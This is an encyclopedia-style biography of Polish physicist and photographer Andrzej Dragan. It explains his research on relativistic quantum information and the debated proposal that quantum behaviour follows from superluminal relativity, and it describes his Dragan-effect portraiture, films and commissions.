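# Andrzej Dragan: physicist, photographer and commentator on artificial intelligence

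## Education, academic posts and research

Andrzej Dragan is a Polish theoretical physicist at the University of Warsaw, where he works on problems that involve both quantum mechanics and Einstein's theory of relativity. He is also a portrait photographer, a film-maker and one of Poland's best-known explainers of science. He features in debates on artificial intelligence because of this public work, although his academic training and research are in physics. He already had an audience when he published *Quo vAIdis*, his book on AI, in October 2025.

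### Degrees and posts

Dragan earned a master's degree from Warsaw in 2001 and a doctorate in 2006, both cum laude, according to *Autoreferat* (Dragan, 2014), the statement he wrote for his faculty when he applied for a higher degree. Konrad Banaszek supervised his master's and Krzysztof Wódkiewicz his doctorate. *Andrzej Dragan*, a profile on the photography site SHOWstudio, dates the doctorate to 2005. The statement is the better evidence because it is a formal document that also gives the thesis title, *Single photon communication through noisy quantum channels*.

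In an experiment that formed part of his doctoral work, Dragan and his colleagues sent pairs of photons down 20 metres of optical fibre while mechanically disturbing it. The disturbance affects both photons in a pair almost identically, so a message encoded in the relation between them can survive noise that would scramble each photon separately. In the case he analysed, entangled pairs (explained below) made communication 2.5 times as efficient.

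Dragan went to Oxford in 2001 and 2002 on scholarships from the European Science Foundation and the Clarendon Laboratory. He became an assistant professor in Warsaw in 2006 and held research fellowships at Imperial College London in 2008–2009 and the University of Nottingham in 2010–2012. He also lists the Polish Physical Society's first prize for a master's thesis, awards for young scholars from the Foundation for Polish Science in 2003 and 2004, and a grant from Poland's National Science Centre to set up a research group, which ran from 2013 to 2017.

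Most of these entries rest on Dragan's own statements. The short CV published by the Silesian University of Technology and festival biographies such as the Copernicus Festival's *Andrzej Dragan* contain much the same information but don't independently support it. However, he made the 2014 claims in a degree application, to people well placed to check them.

Above the doctorate, Poland has the habilitation, a degree that qualifies a scholar to supervise doctorates, and the title of professor, which the president grants. Dragan applied for the habilitation in March 2014. He held the degree by the time the University of Warsaw announced his 2020 paper with Artur Ekert, in which they argue that central features of quantum mechanics follow from relativity. President Andrzej Duda granted him the title of professor on 29 May 2023, according to *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej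 z dnia 29 maja 2023 r* in the official gazette, Monitor Polski (2023). His University of Warsaw staff entry, *prof. dr hab. Andrzej Dragan*, lists him in the Chair of Quantum Optics and Atomic Physics.

His CV also lists him as a professor at the National University of Singapore. His profile at the university's Centre for Quantum Technologies gives his more exact title, Visiting Research Associate Professor. The profile also lists his textbook *Unusually Special Relativity*, which World Scientific published in 2021.

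### The ideas he works with

An inertial observer is one who moves at constant velocity. A passenger on a train running smoothly along a straight track is a close approximation. Under the principle of relativity, the laws of physics are the same for all inertial observers. If they also all measure the same speed of light, as Einstein assumed, they must disagree about time. In this effect, called time dilation, a clock moving past an observer at speed v runs slow by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light.

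In quantum mechanics, a superposition is a state in which a system combines several possibilities at once, such as different paths or speeds. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to send an atom off fast or slow, the atom has one definite speed, and an onlooker just doesn't know which. This is a classical mixture. In a superposition of fast and slow, the two possibilities interfere, as water waves do, which makes some measurement results more likely than in the mixture and others less likely.

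Two objects are entangled when nobody can reproduce their shared quantum state by describing each object separately, even with the help of coin tosses. Measurements on the two can agree more closely than they would if each had carried its own instructions from the start. Entanglement does not let anyone send a signal, but it is a useful resource for tasks such as quantum teleportation, which uses it up to transfer a quantum state from one place to another.

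Dragan works on relativistic quantum information, the study of how motion, acceleration and gravity affect quantum states and the information they carry. On his university page, *prof. dr hab. Andrzej Dragan*, he writes, "I do anything quantum & relativistic". The standard theory of quantum information mostly assumes that everyone involved is in one inertial frame. Dragan gave two reasons for going beyond it. The practical reason is that satellite navigation already fails without relativistic corrections, and a quantum successor would need them too. The fundamental reason is that Stephen Hawking's work on black hole evaporation seems to imply that quantum information can be lost for good, which the present theory forbids.

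### A clock with two speeds at once

A moving clock runs slow. Earlier theoretical work had found that the average reading of an idealised clock in a superposition of two speeds differs from that of a clock in a classical mixture of the same speeds. *Quantum time dilation in atomic spectra* (Grochowski, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which Dragan co-authored, examined whether a more realistic clock would show the same difference.

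Their clock is an excited atom. Such an atom sooner or later drops to its lowest energy and emits a photon, and its average lifetime serves as the tick. A moving atom takes longer to decay, exactly as time dilation requires. The calculation gives the atom two "wave packets" of momentum, that is, two bunches of possible values centred on p₁ and p₂, each with a spread Δ. It then compares the decay rate in the superposition with the rate in the mixture. For two packets of equal weight the relative difference is

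$$\gamma_Q^{-1}=\frac{(p_2-p_1)^2\cos\phi}{8m^2c^2\left[\cos\phi+e^{(p_2-p_1)^2/4\Delta^2}\right]}$$

where m is the atom's mass and φ the relative phase, which fixes whether the two packets reinforce or cancel each other where they overlap.

In quantum time dilation, the atom's decay rate depends on the average of its squared momentum. When the packets are in phase, interference makes momenta midway between p₁ and p₂ more likely. This lowers the average, so the atom decays slightly faster than in the mixture. When the packets are out of phase, it decays more slowly. If they are far apart compared with their spread, the exponential in the denominator becomes very large and the effect disappears. The prediction follows from accepted physics, which makes it fairly safe but limits what a successful test would reveal.

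The correction is of order v²/c², like ordinary time dilation, so it is tiny at laboratory speeds. A clock moving at 10 metres per second loses about one second in 57 million years. Experimenters have still observed ordinary time dilation in atoms moving that slowly, and Grochowski and colleagues suggested that clocks built on a single aluminium ion offer the best chance of detecting the correction. The leading relativistic shift in these clocks is about 10⁻¹⁵ of their frequency, and they can resolve shifts below 10⁻¹⁸. Because the ion's spectral line is so narrow, a well-chosen superposition could change the line's strength at one frequency by as much as 40 per cent.

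The required superposition was difficult to make. Experimenters had produced wide enough superpositions of motion in ytterbium ions, but the test needs one in an ion with a very narrow spectral line. Beams of strontium atoms, the other candidate, reached a speed difference of 1 metre per second with a spread of only 0.02. By the paper's scaling rule, the effect would then be around 10⁻¹⁹, too small to measure.

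The correction was identical to the one for the idealised clock, and the paper cites this as support for the conjecture that quantum time dilation affects all clocks alike. The agreement is encouraging, but both models rest on the same relativistic mechanics and, according to the paper, experiment must settle the matter.

### What acceleration does to entanglement

According to the Unruh effect, a uniformly accelerated observer finds a warm bath of particles where an inertial observer finds empty space. In *Ideal clocks*, Lorek, Louko and Dragan (2015) argued that this bath must disturb any clock based on the decay of unstable particles. Such a clock cannot be ideal in the textbook sense, they argued, because its rate does not depend on its momentary speed alone. Such results also bear on gravity, because under Einstein's equivalence principle the local effects of acceleration match those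 of gravity.

Physicists already knew that entanglement seems to weaken when one of the parties accelerates, and a natural suspicion fell on the Unruh particles: perhaps they drown the signal in noise. Ahmadi, Lorek and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of relativistic acceleration on localized two-mode Gaussian quantum states*, a paper with Dragan as its last author, found otherwise. An inertial experimenter prepares two wave packets, each confined to its own region of space, and two accelerated observers measure them. The change of viewpoint acts like a noisy communication line:

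$$\sigma' = M\sigma M^{T}+N$$

Here σ is the table of correlations that describes the prepared state, and σ′ is the table that the accelerated observers find. M describes how well their detectors match the original packets, and N is the added noise, including noise from Unruh particles.

For states other than the vacuum, the noise term N hardly matters. Nearly all the loss comes from M, because a wave packet that matches an inertial detector no longer matches an accelerated one. The vacuum also contains entanglement, which accelerated observers can in principle pick up, and in that case the whole effect comes from N. These correlations vanish at large distances, and the entanglement can disappear abruptly as the observers move apart.

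The paper partly corrected earlier methods, including Dragan's own. In 2010 he and four colleagues had used "Unruh modes", mathematically convenient waves that extend through all of space. Ahmadi and colleagues called these waves unphysical and showed that the "acceleration" in earlier results of this kind was a parameter with no physical meaning. Dragan had already conceded in his 2014 statement that nobody could realistically produce such waves, and had by then moved to localised wave packets.

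Dragan and two co-authors found in 2013 that when one such packet is at rest and the other accelerates, their entanglement fades as the acceleration grows, but retuning the detector recovers almost all of it over a wide range of accelerations. Some entanglement remains even at infinite acceleration, because only half of the packet can end up behind the observer's horizon, the boundary beyond which no signal can reach someone who keeps accelerating. *Effect of relativistic acceleration on tripartite entanglement in Gaussian states* (Szypulski, Grochowski and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to three parties. In that case, acceleration removes a larger share of the entanglement when there was more to begin with.

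All of this work is theoretical because the accelerations required are so large. In related work on entanglement created by shaking a mirrored cavity, the acceleration needed is of the order of c²/L, where L is the cavity's length. For a cavity one metre long, that is roughly 10¹⁶ times the acceleration of gravity on Earth. Dragan called this practically impossible to reach and proposed repeating a gentler motion in time with the cavity's natural resonances, so that the entanglement builds up with each cycle.

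### Entanglement across a black hole's horizon

In June 2026, in a question-and-answer session on the Polish website Wykop, *AMA Andrzej Dragan zapraszam do zadawania pytań*, Dragan said that he and a student had just released a paper on detecting entanglement through the event horizon of a black hole. A first version of the paper, *Detection of quantum entanglement across the event horizon* (Michalski and Dragan, 2025), had been online since December 2025, and the current version dates from July 2026.

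In the thought experiment, someone prepares two wave packets where the horizon of a collapsing star will form. One mostly falls in and the other mostly escapes. An observer called Rob, hovering outside in a rocket, has to decide whether the packets were entangled or independent and thermal. Each packet taken alone looks exactly the same in both cases, and one of them is behind the horizon, so Rob should only be able to guess.

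Rob can do better because quantum theory does not allow a wave packet of this kind to have a sharp edge. Its tail fades gradually, so part of the infalling packet's tail stays outside. If Rob's detector responds to both that tail and the escaping packet, his readings show the correlations between the two, which a detector matched only to the escaping packet would miss.

Michalski and Dragan calculated one numerical example, using strongly entangled packets of about a hundred quanta each on average. In the best configuration, Rob's chance of error is at most about 0.22, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and stronger entanglement would lower it further. Packets centred too far from the horizon have negligible tails on the other side. If they are too close, Hawking radiation, which corresponds to the Unruh particles in this description, obscures the difference.

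The model is heavily simplified. It treats space as one-dimensional, replaces the region near the horizon with an accelerated observer in flat space, and ignores how the packets change during the collapse. Rob must know in advance which two preparations are possible. He measures only the part of the packet that stayed outside the black hole, so no signal escapes and causality is not violated. The paper's closing suggestion that such results may offer a new way to study whether black holes destroy information goes well beyond what the calculation establishes. Salih (2026), in *Gravitationally Induced Entanglement Across an Event Horizon*, has since made the bolder proposal that two particles could become entangled after one of them has crossed the horizon.

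Dragan also told the Wykop users that he was studying some physics he had so far avoided, because he needed it for a project that he and his collaborators had started a few months earlier.

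## The proposal that quantum behaviour follows from relativity

Physicists usually take quantum randomness as a starting point. They can calculate the chance that an unstable particle will decay in the next second, but they have no agreed account of why there is only a chance. Dragan and Ekert (2019) proposed in *Quantum principle of relativity*, which appeared in the *New Journal of Physics* in 2020, that relativity explains this randomness. They drop the usual restriction to observers slower than light and argue that unpredictable events, motion along several paths at once and the mathematics of quantum probability then follow.

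The proposal turns an old objection into an argument in its favour. In 1917 Richard Tolman argued that faster-than-light signals would lead to paradoxes, because for some observers the effect would happen before its cause. In *Why devil plays dice?* (2008), Dragan argued that faster-than-light particles and observers would produce no paradoxes and allow no faster-than-light messages. They would disturb causality only in the way that quantum theory does. His later paper with Ekert develops this argument.

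### Two families of observers

The derivation starts with one dimension of space. One inertial observer gives each event a position x and a time t, and a second, moving at constant velocity V relative to the first, gives it x′ and t′. Dragan and Ekert look for every formula linking the two sets of coordinates that respects the principle of relativity. They do this without assuming that everyone measures the same speed of light, an approach that goes back to 1910.

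No place or moment is special, so the formula must be linear: x′ = A(V)x + B(V)t. The second observer sits at x′ = 0 and moves along x = Vt, which gives B = −VA. Reversing the direction of an axis can change the formula only by a sign. That leaves two options, A(−V) = A(V) or A(−V) = −A(V). Comparing three observers in relative motion then shows that

$$\frac{A(V)A(-V)-1}{V^2A(V)A(-V)}=K$$

has the same value K at every velocity. The derivation does not fix K. Dragan and Ekert set it to 1/c² to match the universe we live in. The first option then gives the textbook Lorentz transformation, which works only for V below c:

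$$x'=\frac{x-Vt}{\sqrt{1-V^2/c^2}},\qquad t'=\frac{t-Vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1-V^2/c^2}}$$

The second option works only for V above c:

$$x'=\pm\frac{V}{|V|}\,\frac{x-Vt}{\sqrt{V^2/c^2-1}},\qquad t'=\pm\frac{V}{|V|}\,\frac{t-Vx/c^2}{\sqrt{V^2/c^2-1}}$$

The overall sign is a convention, and Dragan and Ekert choose the minus.

The two families treat the squared interval, c²t² − x², differently. This quantity is positive if a clock could travel from the origin to the event, and negative if only something superluminal could. Take the event x = 0, ct = 1, a tick of a clock at rest at the first observer's origin. Its squared interval is +1. An observer moving at 0.6c finds ct′ = 1.25 and x′ = −0.75, which again gives +1. For an observer moving at 2c, the square root is √3 and the plus sign gives

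$$ct'=\frac{1}{\sqrt3},\qquad x'=-\frac{2}{\sqrt3},\qquad c^2t'^2-x'^2=\frac13-\frac43=-1$$

The minus sign would reverse both coordinates without changing the −1. For this observer, time and space have exchanged roles, and the resting clock moves at twice the speed of light. Light has a squared interval of zero, so both families still agree on its speed. At infinite speed the exchange is complete, with x′ = ct and ct′ = x.

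All of this is algebra except the value of K. The physical assumption is that the second pair of formulas describes real points of view and that the principle of relativity also applies to them.

### Chance, paths and amplitudes

If particle A emits a tachyon, a hypothetical faster-than-light particle, and a distant particle B absorbs it, some ordinary observers will find the order reversed, with B emitting and A absorbing. Suppose something in A's past fixed the moment of emission. Nothing in B's past fixed when the tachyon would arrive, so observers who see B as the emitter would find no local cause for the emission. Emission would then have a local, deterministic explanation in some frames but not in others, which the principle of relativity rules out. Dragan and Ekert conclude that it has no such explanation in any frame.

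They extend this to ordinary matter by considering the decay of an ordinary particle from an infinitely fast frame. In that frame the particle and its products are all superluminal, so the decay has no local, deterministic explanation. By the principle of relativity, it has none in our frame either. The first step assumes tachyons and the second assumes superluminal observers. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument excludes only local causes. Sen, Salzger and Vilasini (2026), in *Causal Trade-Offs in Superluminal Extensions of Relativity. A no-go theorem*, point out that it is compatible with a deterministic theory in which distant things help determine the moment of emission.

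The argument for several paths uses a photon that leaves A, bounces off a mirror M and arrives at B. For the infinitely fast observer, for whom time and space are exchanged, the photon leaves the mirror in two directions at once, towards A and towards B. If a detector absorbs it on one path, a detector on the other finds nothing. Further scattering adds more paths. The two paths follow from the transformation, but a quantum superposition also shows interference, which this example lacks.

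Interference enters with the third claim. Dragan and Ekert give each path a phase φ, proportional to the time that a clock carried along it would record. They then look for a probability-like quantity P that depends on the phases of all n paths and meets three conditions:

- Relabelling the paths makes no difference.
- Reversing the sign of every phase, which corresponds to running time backwards, makes no difference.
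- If all the paths pass through one intermediate point, the values of P for the two halves of the journey multiply.

The simplest solution is

$$P=\frac{1}{n^{\beta}}\left(\sum_k e^{\alpha\phi_k}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\sum_k e^{-\alpha\phi_k}\right)^{\gamma}$$

with α, β and γ constant. When the number of paths grows without limit, P can stay finite only if α is imaginary. The first bracket then becomes a sum of terms e^{i|α|φ}, which is the complex probability amplitude of quantum theory. With γ = 1 and two paths, P is proportional to 2 + 2cos(|α|(φ₁ − φ₂)), so the paths can reinforce or cancel each other. This step is a real derivation, but the conditions are choices and they leave γ free. Setting it to 1 gives the standard quantum rule that probability is the squared size of the amplitude.

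### Whether the extra observers exist

An ordinary observer moving at c/2 would assign ct′ = 2/√3 and x′ = −1/√3 to the clock tick in the example above. With the minus convention, these are the superluminal observer's numbers with the labels "time" and "space" swapped. Grudka and Wójcik (2021), in *Galilean invariance without superluminal particles*, showed that a superluminal transformation at speed V always equals an ordinary one at c²/V followed by this swap of labels.

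Grudka and Wójcik read the second family as ordinary observers with their axes misnamed. It describes something new only if there are clocks that would measure t′ and rulers that would measure x′, and they called the existence of such instruments a hidden assumption. They added that a clock carried along with a particle records a definite time, on which everybody must agree, so whether the particle is superluminal can't depend on the observer.

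Dragan and Ekert (2022), in *Reply to Galilean invariance without superluminal particles*, answered that they had not hidden any assumption. They argued that the principle of relativity sets no limit on an observer's speed, so the extra assumption is the one that excludes superluminal observers. They also denied that the labels are arbitrary, because an observer is at rest in her own frame and her time axis must therefore run along her own path.

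The point about labels is sound in that superluminal observers, if they exist, have the axes Dragan and Ekert describe. But the principle that the laws are the same for all inertial observers doesn't establish which observers exist, so the proposal remains conditional. If superluminal frames are physically real, local determinism is hard to maintain.

### Disputes over chance and paths

Del Santo and Horvat accepted the frames for the sake of argument but disputed the conclusions Dragan and Ekert drew from them. They suggested that a local deterministic account might hold in one frame and only seem to be missing in the other. In *Reply to the comment on "Quantum principle of relativity"* (June 2022), Dragan and Ekert responded that this requires either a privileged frame or superdeterminism, the view that no two physical systems are ever truly independent. Del Santo and Horvat also objected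 that the argument, if it worked, would rule out local probabilistic explanations too. As a counterexample, Dragan and Ekert gave the muon, an unstable particle whose constant decay rate doesn't depend on its history. A tachyon source likewise independent of its history would be random and local in every frame.

The exchange about paths went less well for the proposal. Del Santo and Horvat noted that a detector can register an object and send it on, in which case both detectors in the mirror experiment would fire. Dragan and Ekert agreed that their argument doesn't cover such cases. It applies only to objects that nobody can detect without destroying or disturbing them, a restriction they welcomed as consistent with quantum mechanics. But classical physics sets no limit in principle on how gently one can detect a particle, so the restriction assumes part of what the argument was meant to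 explain. Dragan and Ekert also agreed that a change of frame can't produce every kind of superposition. Grudka, Stempin and colleagues (2023), in *Superluminal observers do not explain quantum superpositions*, went further and concluded that a consistent analysis of the experiment in both frames does not explain multiple paths at all.

Ryszard Horodecki found the idea inspiring but doubted that it was complete. In *Comment on 'Quantum principle of relativity'*, Horodecki (2023) asked whether all of quantum theory follows from it. Dragan and Ekert (2023) answered "We don't know yet" in their *Reply to the comment on "Quantum principle of relativity"*. They described probability amplitudes as the simplest solution that fits relativity, but not necessarily the only one. They also agreed with Horodecki that the derivation of amplitudes uses only ordinary observers. Superluminal observers supply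 the reason for considering probabilities and multiple paths.

Horodecki distinguished the randomness of decays from the randomness of measurement results. Dragan and Ekert replied that every measurement reduces to interactions between particles, such as a photon striking an electron in a detector, and that their argument covers these interactions. Horodecki also raised the possibility of a universe that is quantum but not relativistic. Dragan and Ekert compared this to a universe where planets follow ellipses for some reason other than gravity, which would not stop gravity from being the reason in ours.

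### Three dimensions of space

The real world has three dimensions of space, and there the two families can't be equivalent. Marchildon, Antippa and Everett had shown in 1983 that a symmetry containing both would also have to contain changes of scale that depend on direction, which nobody observes. If the superluminal observer moves along x and the other two directions stay as they are, the squared interval becomes

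$$c^2t^2-x^2-y^2-z^2=-c^2t'^2+x'^2-y'^2-z'^2$$

On the right-hand side, t′, y′ and z′ have the same sign and x′ has the opposite sign. Dragan and Ekert took this to mean that a superluminal observer has three time coordinates and one space coordinate.

Such observers could tell that they were superluminal, so the full principle of relativity no longer holds between the two families of observers. Dragan and Ekert replace it with a weaker one, the "quantum principle of relativity" of their title. Under this principle, whether a process has a local, deterministic account must not depend on the observer. This followed from the ordinary principle in one spatial dimension, but in three it has to be postulated, and the postulate is close to the conclusion it is meant to support.

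Dragan, Dębski and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Relativity of superluminal observers in 1+3 spacetime* (2022), which appeared in *Classical and Quantum Gravity* in 2023. They first had to redefine velocity. They defined speed as the change in the single space coordinate divided by the length of the step through three-dimensional time. Under this definition, light still travels at c for every observer.

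They then turned to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. An ordinary particle traces a line, with one position for each moment. With three time dimensions, the corresponding object is a three-dimensional surface, and some of the solutions match no known particle or collection of particles. To get equivalent results for both families of observers, Dragan and colleagues had to describe matter with a field, a quantity that has a value at every point of space and time. They concluded that extended relativity requires physics to use fields, but left open whether the field theory must be the standard quantum one.

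In *The (1+3)-dimensional 'quantum principle of relativity' is Einstein's principle of relativity* (2025), first circulated in October 2024, Lake disputes that the three-dimensional transformation is new. Lake substitutes v = c²/V, which turns a speed of 2c into c/2, and recovers the ordinary Lorentz formulas with the names "space" and "time" swapped. When V is infinite, v is zero, so the observer stays at rest and only the names change.

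There are 24 ways to match the four old coordinates with the four new ones. According to Lake, six of them are ordinary relativity with the coordinates renamed, and the other 18 give results that depend on which direction is called z. He exempts the theory with one space dimension, where there is only one space axis to swap with time and the squared interval really does change sign. If he is right, the 2023 theory doesn't generalise the 2020 one, and the argument works only in a universe with one dimension of space.

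Dragan and Ekert's earlier answer about labels helps only partly here. A superluminal observer's path lies within the three dimensions they call time. But Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many observers on non-parallel paths would all be at rest relative to one another, so being at rest no longer determines a single time axis.

### A quantum field theory of tachyons

A tachyon would lose energy as it sped up, and slowing it to the speed of light would take infinite energy. Attempts since the 1960s to build a quantum theory of such particles ran into three problems. The particles' energy had no lower limit, the vacuum was unstable and differed between observers, and changing reference frames violated the commutation rules, which specify how much the order of two quantum operations matters.

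Paczos, Dębski and colleagues, including Ekert and Dragan, traced all three to one cause in *Covariant quantum field theory of tachyons* (2023). Observers can disagree about whether a tachyon was emitted or absorbed, so the number of tachyons present at the start of a process depends on the observer. A theory built only on starting states therefore can't look the same to everyone. The researchers doubled the space of states to include both what someone prepares in the past and what someone detects in the future. The vacuum then means that no tachyons go in and none come out, and all ordinary observers agree on it.

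Jodłowski (2024), in *Covariant quantum field theory of tachyons is unphysical*, objects that the repair removes what makes the theory quantum. In a quantum field theory, the field and its rate of change must not commute, which means that the order in which they are multiplied must matter. Jodłowski calculates that the doubled field commutes with itself at every pair of points, so observers agree on the commutation rules only because everything commutes. Under another reading of the construction, the field does not always commute with itself, but the commutation rules then depend on the observer.

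Paczos and colleagues had already noted that the combined operators commute, and they calculate the outcomes of collisions from the ordinary, undoubled field, so the first objection may not apply to those calculations. Jodłowski's second objection does apply to them. He argues that the formula Paczos and colleagues borrow for tachyons exchanged between other particles violates unitarity, the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. He adds that his arguments don't apply to the 2020 and 2023 papers on superluminal observers.

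The theory has found some acceptance. *Do SN 1987A data yield the three neutrino masses?* (2025), a paper on whether neutrinos might be tachyons, credits the theory with eliminating the old difficulties, but only in passing, as the paper is mainly about data.

### Signals, and the work of 2025 and 2026

Dragan and Ekert maintain that nobody could use tachyons to send a message, because no local operation would control when a source emits them. Recent work has tested whether such uncertainty is enough to prevent signalling. *Superluminal Quantum Reference Frames* (2025), to which Amrapali Sen contributed, builds on the proposal by extending superluminal transformations to observers who are themselves quantum systems. Sen has since co-written two papers that identify limits to the proposal.

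The first, from January 2026, concerns the source of the randomness. Some physicists argue that even classical physics is unpredictable, because a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. Sen and Del Santo (2026), in *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism*, prove that superluminal transformations conflict with this idea under certain other assumptions, including that the universe's information is split roughly equally between past and future. They concede that no general principle guarantees this split, which limits what the theorem establishes.

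The October 2026 theorem by Sen and colleagues is more damaging because it starts from an ordinary message. Alice has a radioactive source behind thick lead. She opens a gate to send a 1 and keeps it shut to send a 0, while Bob watches for a particle. Alice can't predict any individual decay, but she can still communicate because she controls the gate. For an infinitely fast observer, time and space swap roles, so the same message travels faster than light.

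The theorem states that five things can't all be true:

- Alice's choice and Bob's result are correlated.
- Some change of frame breaks the causal order between their laboratories.
- No signal travels faster than light.
- All observers agree on the statistics.
- Alice's choice is free in every frame.

Uncertainty about where and when events happen could restore the order only if it were large enough. If Bob receives the message one second after Alice sends it, the uncertainty in his position would have to be about 300,000 kilometres, but his laboratory is perhaps ten metres across. Letting the statistics vary between observers is also unattractive, because Dragan and Ekert wrote in 2022 that all observers witness the same events.

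Sen and colleagues also call the original reasoning circular. In their view, it relies on the assumption that nobody can control the emission of tachyons, which is what it needed to show. The theorem means that randomness alone won't make a theory with superluminal observers consistent, though it doesn't rule out every such theory.

In their three replies to critics, Dragan and Ekert conceded some points but stood by their main claims. The replies date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't address the theorem about Alice and Bob, Lake's relabelling argument or Jodłowski's objections to the field theory.

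The proposal also lacks experimental support. When Horodecki asked whether it had observable effects, Dragan and Ekert answered that it undoubtedly would if tachyons existed. Physicists have looked for tachyons since the 1960s without an accepted detection. Dragan and Ekert place their hopes in the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass and, at small values, has the mathematical form of a tachyon field. It is not yet known whether their theory can describe the Higgs field.

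## Photography, popular books and public profile

Dragan made electronic music before he became a photographer. According to his website, he won competitions as a teenager in the demoscene, a subculture of hobbyists who wrote programs to show off the graphics and sound a home computer could produce. He took up photography in 2003, while working on his doctorate, and was well known for it within three years, according to Vice's *Meet The Filmmaker Exploring Physics With Haunting VFX*.

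Dragan at first photographed passers-by. One of them, Piotr Kudelski, became a favourite model, according to Dariusz Bochenek's profile of Dragan on the Polish culture site Culture.pl. The blog Visual Diplomacy USA (2018) lists an old sailor, a piano tuner and Jerzy Urban, a former spokesman for Poland's communist government, among his subjects from 2003. He photographed the film director David Lynch in 2005 and the actor Mads Mikkelsen in 2007. The session with Lynch took place over a hotel lunch, and Dragan told Vice that he worked as fast as he could to leave more time to talk. He also said that he had taken fewer than 100 photographs in his life, presumably counting only finished pictures, and had shown about half of them.

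### How a Dragan effect portrait is made

Dragan's portraits emphasise the scars, wrinkles, skin flaws and protruding bones that retouchers usually hide, and often exaggerate perspective. Other photographers named the style the Dragan effect. Vice attributes it to retouching and high dynamic range processing, which keeps detail visible in the darkest and brightest parts of a picture.

In remarks quoted in Napolitano's *Surreality and manipulation* (2015), Dragan compared his work to painting with a digital brush, except that he adds nothing and only heightens traits the sitter already has. A single image could take up to a month. He used one camera and one lens, and he considered the choice of model the most important step. At 30, he told the magazine Bak that he would spend an unlimited budget on casting. When Bak asked how the effect changes the mood of a picture, he answered that if he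 could put it into words, there would be no point in showing his work. He doesn't describe his lighting or software settings in these interviews.

The detailed recipes come from other people. Bochenek mentions hundreds of online tutorials, and the Spanish photography site dzoom records a word for the practice, "draganización". One of the fullest is by Forkie, a member of an internet photography forum, who calls it a personal interpretation. Its main steps are:

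1. **Shadows and highlights.** Forkie lays a black layer over the photograph, in a blending mode that darkens what is underneath, and hides it. A brush at 7 per cent opacity then brings it back where a shadow should be deeper. A white layer does the same for highlights.
2. **Skin texture.** The "clarity" control, set to maximum, increases the contrast between neighbouring areas, so that pores and single hairs stand out. Forkie also raises the overall contrast, lightens the shadows and pulls down the highlights to keep detail in both.
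3. **Colour.** Forkie dulls the colours, then makes the treated layer partly transparent so that some of the earlier colour shows through.
4. **Finishing.** Forkie brightens the irises, darkens the sides of the picture and sharpens the outlines.

A shorter recipe, WeGraphics' *Photoshop Quick Tip*, relies mainly on darkening chosen areas by hand and lightening the eyes.

Unlike Dragan's portraits, Forkie's version first removes spots and blemishes and later smooths the skin, which makes the sitter more conventionally attractive. Its muted colour may also be unfaithful, since Napolitano found Dragan's colours intensely saturated.

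The recipes also start only after someone has taken the photograph. Unique Photo's *How can I create an Andrzej Dragan-style portrait* (2012) reposts an answer from that year to a photographer whose imitations never looked convincing. The answer attributes the failure to the preparation of the original image and a lack of practice. TutKit's *Dragan effect* recommends starting with a face that has well-defined features. Both pieces of advice make sense, because contrast controls magnify differences that are already in the picture. Software can deepen the small shadows that side lighting leaves in the creases of a lined face, but a smooth cheek lit evenly from the front has very few shadows to deepen.

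Dragan said, in a remark quoted by dzoom, that people who expect a portrait to reveal a hidden truth about the sitter would find nothing interesting in his. He told Vice that most of his portraits were closer to self-portraits, and that he wanted to show things people find repulsive in a way that attracts them. By then he also saw a strong visual style as a limitation, which was one of his reasons for turning to film.

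### Films

Dragan wrote, directed and paid for *Hierarchy Lost* (2013), a short film set in the near future with music by Nine Inch Nails. Kudelski plays a man who discovers the "theory of everything", a single account of all physical phenomena, but can understand it only through images and music. In 2014 Dragan founded a production studio called Weird.

His *Physics* series uses the same dark style. The first film, *Time dilation*, is about how gravity, rather than speed, affects clocks. Time runs slower near the Earth, according to his website. The film had millions of views on YouTube and Vimeo, according to *Physics #1. Time dilation by Andrzej Dragan* on the blog Creep Machine. Piotr Stanisławski, writing on the Polish science site Crazy Nauka, called it a film about physics that you will want to forget but won't be able to.

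The second film restages a scene from Lynch's *Lost Highway*, which Dragan had seen 17 times in cinemas by the age of 30. In the scene, a stranger at a party tells the hero that he is also at the hero's house at that moment, and answers the telephone there to prove it. Dragan saw a parallel with quantum particles, which, "to oversimplify things", can be in several places at once. The parallel fails at the telephone call, because a measurement finds a particle in only one place, while the stranger talks to the hero from both places. Dragan told Vice that the films were loose, surreal variations on physics and not an efficient way to make people understand anything new.

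He later made a video for *The Satanist* by the metal band Behemoth (2015) and a segment of the HBO Polska anthology *W domu* ("At Home", 2020), in which Jerzy Nasierowski recites Czesław Miłosz's poem about the end of the world. In October 2025 London MVA chose his video for "Futurama 3", by the Polish rapper Quebonafide, as its music video of the week (*Quebonafide*, 2025). He made it with AI-generated imagery in which the rapper's face shifts and glitches.

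### Awards, exhibitions and commissions

Dragan's CV is the original source for most of his honours, and galleries and festivals have copied it with variations. The most precise version, published by the online gallery PicassoMio, lists medals from the Polish advertising competition KTR in 2006, 2007 and 2008, and a nomination for a Cannes Lion in 2006. For 2007 it also lists a silver from the Corbis Photography Awards, a gold from Golden Drum, a bronze from Epica, and the title of Photographer of the Year from the British magazine *Digital Camera*.

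Published accounts of Dragan's awards don't always agree. A 2022 biography from a festival at the Szczecin Philharmonic credits his Cannes nomination to his work for Converse and Energizer, but Visual Diplomacy USA dates the Converse pictures to 2007 and the Energizer ones to 2008, after the 2006 nomination. The same biography says he won the main award of the "London Film Festival", while his own website names the London Fashion Film Festival, a different event. The website's version is more credible, since he had no reason to understate the prize.

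*Time dilation* won Best in Show from the British magazine *Creative Review* in 2014, according to both his CV and the blog Creep Machine, although the blog may have repeated his own announcement. His website is the only source for several later honours, including a Fryderyk, the Polish music industry's award, for the best video of the year, and a Polish advertisers' title for directing a campaign for the sportswear company 4F. It also lists exhibitions in Milan, London, Paris, Amsterdam, New York and Tokyo, without dates or venues.

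His commissions are better documented. A trade showcase, Production Paradise's *portraiture & celebrity photography* (2010), matches individual pictures to the companies that ordered them: Grey Worldwide for Fairy, Publicis in Brazil for Avon, and The Outfit for the publisher Macmillan. The showcase is promotional, but the companies it names could easily have contradicted it. For the battery maker Energizer, he produced portraits of Marilyn Monroe, Bruce Lee and Adolf Hitler looking older than they were when they died. He also photographed the actor Jim Broadbent for a Channel 4 drama in 2010 and the singer Joss Stone for the animal-rights group PETA in 2016.

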